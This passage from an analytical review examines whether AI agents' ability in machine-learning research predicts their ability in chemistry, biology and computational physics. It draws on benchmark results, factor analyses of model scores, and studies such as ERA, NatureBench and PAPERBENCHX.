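| Identify ions, few candidates | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
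| Identify ions, 15 or more candidates | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Identify a molecule from its spectra, easier version | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The model that did best on the machine learning task also did best on all the other tasks, as expected if skills transfer between fields. But the machine learning score is a poor guide to how well a model will do elsewhere. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.80 on the machine learning task and 0.02 on the harder ion task. The ranking also depends on the scaffold. With ReAct, a scaffold in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, Claude and GPT-4o tied at 0.73 on machine learning, but on circuits Claude scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored zero.

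These comparisons are limited, partly because the machine learning task was a short pipeline with ready-made tools, much easier than a hard Kaggle competition. Tasks could also be difficult for reasons other than hidden causes. Ríos-García and colleagues class operating an atomic force microscope as a workflow, but when they gave the agents less guidance, 16 of the 18 average scores for that task were zero.

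Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in 626 logged agent runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and then searched for patterns. Human experts who checked 25 of the runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels. The agent revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26% of runs, gathered evidence that it did not use in 68%, and stated a hypothesis that it never tested in 53%. It ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

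In one failed run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that the molecule it was trying to identify was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum for that compound had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote that the molecule could not be an isopropyl ester, but then attributed the mismatch to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

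The 26% figure is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent met no contrary evidence and so had nothing to revise. It is more informative to compare the share of runs in which evidence led to a revision with the share in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved, although a single run can contain both. These shares were 41% and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 21% and 24% for GPT-4o. The figure for unused evidence may also overstate the problem, since even a long run counts if the agent neglects a single result. People are an imperfect standard too, since the students in Klahr and Dunbar's study often kept a hypothesis after a result had contradicted it.

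The agents reasoned in much the same way whatever the task required. They left evidence unused in 82% of the workflow runs and 60% of the runs where they had to infer something hidden. In a workflow with a reliable procedure, ignoring a result often does no harm. Machine learning benchmarks may therefore reward a way of working that fails when the agent has to decide between rival explanations.

A further experiment supports this. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. On the machine learning task, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. On tasks that required identifying ions or molecules, success rose only when the agents received nearly the whole solution.

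### The model or the scaffold

A low rate of revision would reflect the software more than the base model if scaffolds could correct it. Ríos-García and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' success rates. The base model's reasoning ability, which they estimated with separate question sets, accounted for 41.4% of the variation the statistical model explained, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues cite both figures in arguing that better scaffolds alone will not produce autonomous scientists.

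The 1.5% describes a choice between two simple scaffolds, ReAct and plain tool calling, so it doesn't show that scaffolds in general matter little. Ríos-García and colleagues say that their scores reflect what minimal scaffolds achieve. On MLE-bench, AIDE roughly doubled GPT-4o's medal rate compared with a general-purpose scaffold. Higher reasoning ability went with more success in every field, but Ríos-García and colleagues estimated that ability separately for each field, from questions about that field. A model could have a high estimate in machine learning and a low one in chemistry, so the 41.4% is not evidence of one general research skill.

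*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol meant to make agents handle hypotheses better by taking them through a cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and belief. An agent that only made plans spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. With the protocol, the agent's beliefs flipped in both directions on every task. The agent assigned those beliefs itself, so the record shows that its stated opinions changed but is weaker evidence that the changes were correct.

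The scaffold in *EvoSCM* (2026) keeps several competing causal models of the system under study and revises them as results come in. It beat other agents at discovering invented physical laws, finding materials and inferring biological networks. The causal models it built with one language model were also useful to other language models.

One change to how agents treat hypotheses improved results in three sciences, which suggests that those sciences share a skill. None of the three tests was a machine learning research benchmark, though. Supporting the shared-component claim would also require a matching gain on tasks like those in RE-Bench.

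### Finding rules in invented worlds

Prior knowledge complicates comparisons between fields. An agent that fails at a chemistry task may lack knowledge of chemistry, or it may test hypotheses badly. Language models are trained on a lot of text about machine learning, and Ríos-García and colleagues found that their three models differed least in knowledge on the machine learning task.

Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tried to remove that complication in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They built five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each governed by about five hidden rules. The rules differ from those on Earth, so textbook knowledge can mislead an agent. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data.

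Rowstron and Chadha's agent, Albert, follows Klahr and Dunbar's loop closely. It explores a world with three to six simulated instruments, and then separate roles propose hypotheses, choose one to test and carry out the experiment. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until Albert submits a theory. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules in that model's best theory.

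GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. If success depended on a single skill at testing and revising hypotheses, the same model should have led in both chemistry and the causal world. Rowstron and Chadha conclude that the worlds require different mixtures of exploration, abstraction, experimental control and persistence. With only three runs per world, some of the difference could be luck, but the gap in chemistry is large.

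Albert's scoring also leaves out part of the skill because it does not penalize wrong rules. A theory with three true rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules, so an agent that never drops a bad hypothesis can still do well. The simulated instruments also return results on request, which makes the worlds more like a machine learning benchmark than a laboratory. ARIA's companion benchmark, Alloy, adds noise and a charge for experiments.

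DiscoveryWorld (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) grades explanations more directly. It is a simulated world with 120 tasks on topics such as radioisotope dating, rocket science and proteomics (the study of proteins). It scores whether the agent completed the task and, separately, whether it discovered the knowledge that explains the answer. An agent that found a working solution by chance would lose marks that it would get on MLE-bench. Agents that had done well in earlier simulated environments failed most of the tasks, but they used 2024 models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

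### Whether stronger models will close the gaps

A defender of the argument can reply that these faults belong to particular models, and that a better model will test hypotheses properly in every field. Some evidence supports this. Albert's scores rose considerably over the six months before June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs in response to contrary evidence in about twice the share of runs that GPT-4o, an older model, did. By late 2026, all three models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested were well behind the leading ones, so the 26% figure should not be used as an estimate for current agents. Kirgis and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote clearly better papers with extended reasoning than without it, although the main faults remained.

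The more recent results are mixed. The mid-2026 models in the shadow evaluations still drew large conclusions from weak experiments. In September 2026, *EvoSCM* improved on other agents by explicitly tracking rival hypotheses, which suggests that agents were not yet doing this well unaided. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 as well as Fable 5.

Bisht and colleagues give a reason to expect slow progress from scale alone. Published papers leave out most of the hypotheses that researchers tried and abandoned, so a model trained on them gets few examples of when to give up an idea. They cite an experiment by Ding and Li (2025) in which language models extended known results in simulated research but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. More such papers would not fill that gap, but different training might. Bisht and colleagues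 recommend training against scientific simulations, and Ríos-García and colleagues say that their own tasks could reward good reasoning as well as correct answers. If developers do this, hypothesis testing could improve quickly in chemistry without a matching rise in Kaggle medals.

A model could also score poorly on machine learning research and still reason well about chemistry if its developer had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues could not run their main experiment on Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited it in this way.

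## Whether ability in machine learning and in other sciences rises together

The common-cause claim is that general model quality raises scores in machine learning and biology together. This could be true even if the two fields shared no research skill. Checking it requires results from many models on many tests, which several groups have now collected.

### One dimension in the benchmark data

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the basic formula:

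$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI found that one capability number per model predicted scores well, whereas it would predict them badly if models had many unrelated abilities.

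Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same data. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, took each model's best result across its reasoning settings, and estimated missing scores from similar cases. The first component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The weight was 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.26 for WeirdML, which asks models to write code that trains small machine learning systems on unusual data. Models that do well on one therefore tend to do well on the other.

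Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Its categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so this is not a direct comparison of machine learning with a laboratory science.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. The number of smaller factors is less certain. *IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) looked for separate skills in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu notes that it found eight factors, and that this number depends on the rule for keeping a factor as well as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to sets of tests that are too narrow to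 cover the relevant abilities.

A dominant dimension can arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. The benchmark data would look much the same in both cases. But if a developer concentrated on machine learning research, its model's biology score would rise in the deep case and could stay flat in the contingent one.

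The second component provides a little evidence for the contingent case. It gives positive weights to tests in which models operate computers or carry out office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI describes it as weak evidence.

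Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with its indices for software engineering and mathematics. In May 2026, Claude models were still ahead of their general level in software engineering, but the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic may have worked on mathematics, or mathematics may have improved along with general ability. The indices can't show whether one subject is improving faster than another, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

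### Removing the effect of release date

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly just because both have risen over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a sample that includes both will show a high correlation even between abilities with little connection. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, especially for benchmarks that cover many years with few models. METR's time horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

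A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related after removing the part that each shares with a third variable. For a machine learning score $m$, a biology score $b$ and release date $t$, it is

$$r_{mb \cdot t} = \frac{r_{mb} - r_{mt}\, r_{bt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mt}^2)(1 - r_{bt}^2)}}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the two scores correlate at 0.90 and that each correlates with release date at 0.93. Then

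$$r_{mb \cdot t} = \frac{0.90 - 0.93 \times 0.93}{1 - 0.93^2} = \frac{0.0351}{0.1351} \approx 0.26$$

After controlling for release date, a correlation that looked nearly perfect becomes weak. Among models released at about the same time, the one with the better machine learning score would be only slightly more likely to have the better biology score. This result depends heavily on how strongly the scores correlate with release date. If that correlation were 0.80 for both scores, the partial correlation would be 0.72, and if it were 0.95, the partial correlation would be slightly below zero. When the trend over time is very strong, an analyst with a few dozen models can't estimate these correlations precisely enough to tell such cases apart reliably.

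The trend is weaker in the data that researchers have analysed than in this illustration. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks, equivalent to correlations of about 0.69 to 0.85. After he removed the trend, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. The table compares the share of variation on the largest dimension before and after the adjustment.

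| Analysis | Models | Before removing date | After removing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 19 | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | 22 | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, twelve benchmarks | 96 configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per base model | 89 | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because Zhu's are shares of the variation that the tests have in common, while Krakauer's are shares of all variation. In both, the general dimension shrinks but remains by far the largest. The size of the reduction is uncertain. In Zhu's main analysis it was 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall.

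Zhu also tested how well a model's date and size predicted its scores on four benchmarks modelled on paid work. Date and size explained 46% of the variation, while the model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77%, so general quality adds information beyond date and size.

Adjusting for release date also removes some real improvement, because later models have better data and training methods, which might raise machine learning and biology scores together. The adjustment suits comparisons of models from the same few months, but a forecast of whether next year's models will be better at biology should include the trend over time.

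Krakauer also removed the general dimension to look for smaller groups of abilities. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce a similar average, because removing the general dimension is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remaining scores must then sum to about zero, and five such quantities with equal spread correlate at −0.25 on average. The differences between pairs are more informative. HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, correlated at −0.68 with GPQA Diamond, while competition mathematics correlated at +0.59 with it. With general quality held constant, models that were relatively good at coding tended to be relatively poor at hard science questions. This is a reason for caution about machine learning research benchmarks, which depend heavily on coding, but the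 evidence comes from only 19 models released between 2023 and 2025.

### Time horizons in different domains

Scores in different fields can rise together and still be far apart in level. METR measures level with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Its main task set covers software and research engineering and includes RE-Bench. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to other kinds of work by reanalysing nine existing benchmarks.

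METR's statistical model assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor, about 1.8 on METR's own tasks. An AI model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed the same factor and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. METR warns that this can cause large errors, particularly when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

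| Domain | Horizon in mid-2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubled about every 20 months |

A strong correlation between abilities in two fields is little help in judging whether a model has reached a particular level in one of them. A model's horizons for coding and computer use, for example, could rise almost exactly together while one was a hundred times longer than the other. Predicting the computer-use horizon from the coding horizon would require measuring the gap between them first. This study doesn't measure that gap for laboratory biology because it includes no laboratory science. Its only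 natural science benchmark was GPQA Diamond, where the time people needed no longer predicted whether the best models would succeed.

The horizons in the table are long out of date, but METR (2026) still states that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. It also describes its own figures as imprecise. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon on them should not be read as a horizon for science in general.

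### Uneven results across the sciences

Tests built by scientists show how much a single model's ability varies from task to task. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which covers biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts chose research projects they cared about, divided them into 43 recurring research scenarios and wrote or generated 1,125 questions for them. One scenario is working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra.

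Three different models achieved the best scores, which were 0.71 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry, 0.75 in materials and 0.60 in physics. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. Scores varied much more within a field than between fields. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule and 0.23 on working out structures from magnetic resonance spectra. A single chemistry score would not show this difference, and a machine learning score would be even less likely to show it.

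Improvements that raise scores in coding and mathematics helped less here. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high changed its score by two points or less in three of the four fields, but raised it by seven points in chemistry. GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, and did clearly worse in eight scenarios. GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason at length before answering, averaged 0.491 over all scenarios, only slightly above GPT-4o's 0.489, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. Explicit reasoning did help, as DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3.1, which shares its base model, in all four fields.

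Two of the models also have MLE-bench results. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions and averaged 0.489 on the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, while GPT-5 won medals in 35.1% and averaged 0.658. GPT-5 scored higher on both, but two models are too few to establish a correlation. They also came out more than a year apart and used different scaffolds on MLE-bench. These results are therefore consistent with the common-cause claim but don't test it.

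The models' mistakes provide better evidence of a common cause. Song and colleagues compared the leading models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic and found that they did well and badly in much the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation across scenarios was above 0.8 for every pair of models. The models often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, which Song and colleagues think may come from similar training data. If so, shared training data gives different companies' models the same gaps as well as the same strengths, and a higher machine learning score doesn't guarantee that any particular gap has closed.

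Song and colleagues also tested models on eight whole projects, in which a model proposed hypotheses, received results and revised its ideas. No model led on every project. The Decoder reports that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best metal compounds among millions of candidates, although they had done poorly on questions about such compounds. In planning chemical syntheses, models that had scored well on questions proposed routes that did not work. If question scores predict success this poorly on projects in the same topic, scores from another field are unlikely to predict it closely. The tests used 2025 models, so current models score higher, and the differences between scenarios may also have narrowed.

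### Specialised models and refusals

A developer can also raise a model's biology score by specialising it. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) presents OpenAI's benchmark of 750 life science tasks, written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. Tasks include interpreting data from a tumour sample and designing a DNA construct. The model gives one answer to each task, which the grader scores against an average of about 25 criteria. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

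In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life science model, passed 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. GPT-Rosalind's largest gains over GPT-5.5 were in explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising results. It gained almost nothing on criteria that required producing an exact sequence or structure. Ranking models by general quality or machine learning skill could easily miss a specialised model like this one. This is a problem for ruling out dangerous abilities, because a developer can add biological skill to a general model after it fails a machine learning test. Liu and colleagues did not test machine learning, so their results don't show whether GPT-Rosalind also improved at it.

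General rankings also don't show how models of similar overall quality differ on individual tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.5 overall but had the highest score of all five models on 214 tasks. The comparison includes no Claude models or newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the top-scoring model, though an independent group of 453 reviewers judged the tasks realistic. Liu and colleagues caution that the scores measure performance on self-contained tasks and don't directly estimate the effect on research.

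Refusals can distort comparisons of a model's ability in machine learning and biology. Developers train models to decline some biological requests, or add filters that block them, because the answers could help someone make a weapon. A model that refuses a task gets few or no points for it, just as it would if it couldn't do the task.

Suppose a model attempts every task in a biology set and passes 50%. Its successor could pass 65%, but it refuses 30% of the tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, so it scores 0.70 × 65%, or 45.5%. If its machine learning score rose, the two fields would appear to move in opposite directions although ability had risen in both. Across many models, stronger safeguards on newer releases would weaken the measured correlation. The distortion would be greatest for dangerous topics, where safety evaluators most need accurate scores. Limits like those on Fable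 5's AI research abilities can distort machine learning scores in the same way.

Liu and colleagues excluded or restricted material that could create biological safety risks. This probably reduces refusals, but it makes the benchmark less informative about dangerous work. An evaluator who can use a version of the model without safeguards can measure its ability more directly. Without that access, the evaluator can count refusals separately and calculate the pass rate on attempted tasks. In the example this gives the correct 65%, but it would overstate the model's ability if most of the refused tasks were ones it would have failed.

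## Computational research in physics, chemistry and biology

Computational research is scientific work done wholly on computers, by simulation or data analysis. Skill in machine learning research should carry over to it more easily than to any other kind of science, because an agent needs only the files, code and processor time it already has on a machine learning benchmark. An agent that could not apply its skills to genomics data would be unlikely to apply them to laboratory work, but success with genomics data would not show that it could do laboratory work.

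### A search method tuned on Kaggle

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from Google. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system that writes programs to maximise a score. For example, it might write a program that forecasts hospital admissions and is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts.

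ERA starts with a description of the task, the data and the code that computes the score. A language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs it has produced so far. To choose which one, ERA gives each program $u$ a priority:

$$\text{priority}(u) = r(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}$$

Here $r(u)$ rises with the program's rank among the $n$ programs written so far, $V(u)$ is one plus the number of later programs that descend from $u$, and $N$ is the sum of $V$ over all programs. The first term favours programs that score well, the second favours programs that ERA has seldom built on, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. When rewriting the leading program stops helping, ERA can go back to a weaker one and try a different direction.

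Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 Kaggle "playground" competitions from 2023, which are practice contests in predicting numbers or categories. These contests suited them partly because a high score does not require solving a sophisticated scientific problem. They found that $c = 1$ worked well, tried several other designs, including more elaborate agents, and kept the one that did best across the 16 contests. That design also beat AIDE, the scaffold behind the first top score on MLE-bench. They then applied ERA to problems in genomics, epidemiology, neuroscience, satellite imagery, time series and numerical integration. This is close to the coaching test of the shared-component claim, because the developers improved performance on machine learning tasks and then measured performance elsewhere.

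The genomics problem concerns single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in individual cells. Two laboratories that sequence the same tissue get slightly different readings because their equipment and chemicals differ. Software has to remove these differences, called batch effects, without erasing the real differences between cell types. OpenProblems, a public leaderboard, compares methods on six datasets with 13 metrics. ERA optimised its programs on a separate dataset, and Aygün and colleagues then tested them on the leaderboard's 1.7 million cells. With no advice, ERA wrote a program that resembled ComBat, the best published method, but scored higher.

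ERA did better still when Aygün and colleagues gave it summaries of published methods. Its version beat the original for eight of the nine methods they tried. The best program, which scored 14% above ComBat, was a version of BBKNN, a method that links each cell to the most similar cells in every batch. On its 429th attempt, ERA added a step that applies ComBat's correction before the search for similar cells. Making the same change by hand also improved the published BBKNN.

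Aygün and colleagues report that 40 of the 87 new methods ERA produced beat every entry on the leaderboard. Most of the 40 started from ideas that biologists had already published. Of the 55 programs that combined two existing methods, 29 beat the leaderboard, compared with only one of the 12 that began with a proposal from Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates hypotheses. The search procedure carried over from Kaggle, but much of the biology came from the literature.

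In epidemiology, Aygün and colleagues compared ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions with those that teams send weekly to a hub coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. ERA's average error score for the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's official combined forecast. However, the teams had forecast live, while ERA was run afterwards on data as of 1 May 2025, which may have given it an advantage. Aygün and colleagues also report 14 forecasting strategies that beat the official forecast, but over a test period of only three weeks.

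Aygün and colleagues also separated the effect of the search procedure from that of the language model. For each of five models, they compared ERA with the best of many independent attempts by the same model at forecasting influenza.

| Model | Genomics, independent attempts | Genomics, ERA | Forecasting, independent attempts | Forecasting, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
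| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Higher scores are better in genomics, and lower scores are better in forecasting. Scores typically vary between runs by about 0.01 in genomics and about 1 in forecasting, and GPT-5's vary more. ERA therefore clearly helped the two Gemini models and Mistral Medium on both tasks, but its effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 did so well on genomics without ERA's search that ERA added nothing. Aygün and colleagues expect this to happen on more tasks as models improve.

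These results are good evidence of near transfer, in which the tasks are alike and only the subject changes. Every problem ERA was given had the form of a Kaggle contest, with data, a metric and a program to improve. A sharper test of the shared skill would check whether the designs that lost on Kaggle also lost in genomics. The work has since passed peer review, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, announced its publication in *Nature* in May 2026. Google Research (2026) reports that its scientists have used the system in cosmology, atmospheric monitoring, epidemiology and neuroscience.

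### Matching the best results in Nature journals

Aygün and colleagues chose their own test problems, so they may have favoured ones that suited ERA. For *NatureBench*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used fixed rules to filter about 2,500 research articles published in ten Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. They ended with 90 tasks in fields such as cell biology, protein biology and molecular design.

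A paper passed the filter only if its core contribution included a machine learning task. Its authors also had to claim the best result on a metric that a program could compute, using public data of no more than 50 gigabytes. The filter excluded laboratory experiments, pure theory, and studies in which machine learning was only an auxiliary tool. All 90 problems therefore apply machine learning to another field's data, and 36 of them come from one journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Fewer than 4% of the articles became tasks. Some were dropped because of missing data or faulty task packages, so that figure is not an estimate of how much science takes this form.

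The agent receives the problem and the data but not the paper. It has four hours, usually with one GPU and always without web search, and it can submit answers repeatedly to a service that returns their scores on the hidden test data. Wang and colleagues measure the relative gap between the agent's result $m$ and the published result $s$:

$$g = \frac{m - s}{|s|}$$

The sign of $g$ flips for metrics where lower is better, and $g$ is averaged for tasks with several datasets. An agent matches the published result if $g$ is at least 0 and surpasses it if $g$ is above 0.1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, matching the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and surpassing it on 17.8%. GPT-5.5 matched it on 44.4% and surpassed it on 14.4%.

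The share of results surpassed understates what the agents can do, because surpassing a result requires a 10% improvement, which is sometimes impossible or nearly so. If a metric cannot exceed 1, no agent can improve on a published score above 0.91 by 10%. One chemistry task has a published accuracy of 0.908 in predicting reaction products, so an agent would need 99.9% accuracy to surpass it. The share of results matched is a fairer measure, but it is inflated because agents get exact feedback on test data and can keep whichever submission happens to fit that data best. Newer models have come out since these tests.

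Wang and colleagues classified the methods in 900 runs by ten of the models. Of the runs that matched the published result, 45.5% did so by turning the problem into supervised prediction, or training a model on labelled examples to predict the answer. Together with tuning, engineering and larger models, this accounted for 82.7% of the successes, while reasoning about the scientific domain accounted for 8.3%.

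One task comes from a study of genes associated with cancer. The agent receives eight networks that link genes, 64 numbers describing each gene, and labels for some of the genes, and it has to label the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 trained a graph neural network, a model that uses information about a gene's neighbours to make a prediction for that gene, and averaged many versions of it. Its sixth submission scored 17.7% above the published result. The agent recognised the type of prediction problem and solved it well, but Wang and colleagues note that it did not propose a new way of finding cancer genes.

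Another task consists of 19 prediction problems on DNA sequences. The published method uses a model pretrained on a large amount of DNA. GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions and finished 14% behind that method. Nobody could repeat the pretraining in four hours on one GPU, so this failure reflects limited computing power more than the agent's grasp of genomics. Across all failed runs, the two most common causes were an unsuitable choice of method (45.1%) and a shortage of time or computing power (24.4%).

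Claude Opus 4.7 wins medals in most of its MLE-bench attempts. Its lower success rate here does not mean that it is less able in biology than in Kaggle competitions, because matching the best published method is harder than earning a medal, and the MLE-bench runs had more time and a specialised scaffold.

### When the software is part of the problem

Much computational science involves no fitting of models to data. An engineer designing an antenna, or a chemist calculating the course of a reaction, uses a simulator, a program that computes what physical laws predict for a system the user describes. The user chooses the shapes and materials, the conditions at the edges of the simulated region, and how finely to divide space. If the user describes the wrong system, the simulator still returns plausible numbers. For this reason, UniPat AI argues in *PAPERBENCHX* that the software environment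 is part of the scientific problem outside machine learning.

The company's benchmark has 93 tasks, each from a different published paper, in 12 research areas. They run in ten scientific software environments, including HFSS for antennas, Meep for light, Quantum ESPRESSO for electrons in materials and AutoDock Vina for the binding of molecules to proteins. The agent receives the paper, a description of the result to reproduce, and the software. The time limit ranges from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7, and the agent must submit code that one script can run from start to finish.

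The evaluator then deletes every result the agent produced, runs the script in a fresh copy of the environment without internet access, and counts only the files this run creates, so a number the agent copied from the paper gets no credit. UniPat AI scores each task with a hidden rubric of weighted criteria, as in PaperBench.

The criteria fall into three stages. Modelling covers whether the agent described the right system, Execution covers whether the simulation ran and reached a stable answer, and Validation covers whether the results support the paper's claim. For example, the validation criteria for a grating that reflects light at certain wavelengths include checking that the power going in equals the power coming out. UniPat AI counts a paper as fully reproduced if its score is above 90%. UniPat AI's experts had already completed every task with the same software, so the results are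 attainable.

The table shows five of the ten agents. The mean score includes partial credit, and the last three columns give the share of points earned in each stage.

| Agent | Fully reproduced | Mean score | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 59.1% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.9% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 55.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
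| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5% | 52.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 7.5% | 45.5% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |

GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 papers and Fable 5.1 reproduced 12. With only one scored attempt per task for each agent, that gap is too small to separate them. There were 71 tasks that no agent completed. Validation was the weakest stage for all ten agents, with an average score of 42.9%, compared with 62.7% for modelling and 61.8% for execution. Of the 304 attempts that earned at least 80% of the points for both modelling and execution, only 53 were full reproductions.

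Average scores ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. The materials score comes from only four tasks on standard quantities such as the surface energy of aluminium. Researchers have calculated these quantities many times, so the models had probably seen many worked examples. The overall figures mostly reflect one branch of physics and engineering, because 70 of the 93 tasks concern antennas, other radio-frequency devices or optics. Eight tasks are in chemistry. Five are in biology, which is too few to show how well these agents do computational biology.

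### A simulated antenna that did not match the paper

One of the failed tasks requires the agent to simulate two versions of an eight-antenna design for a 5G smartphone and show that they perform as the paper reports. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each got less than half of the points.

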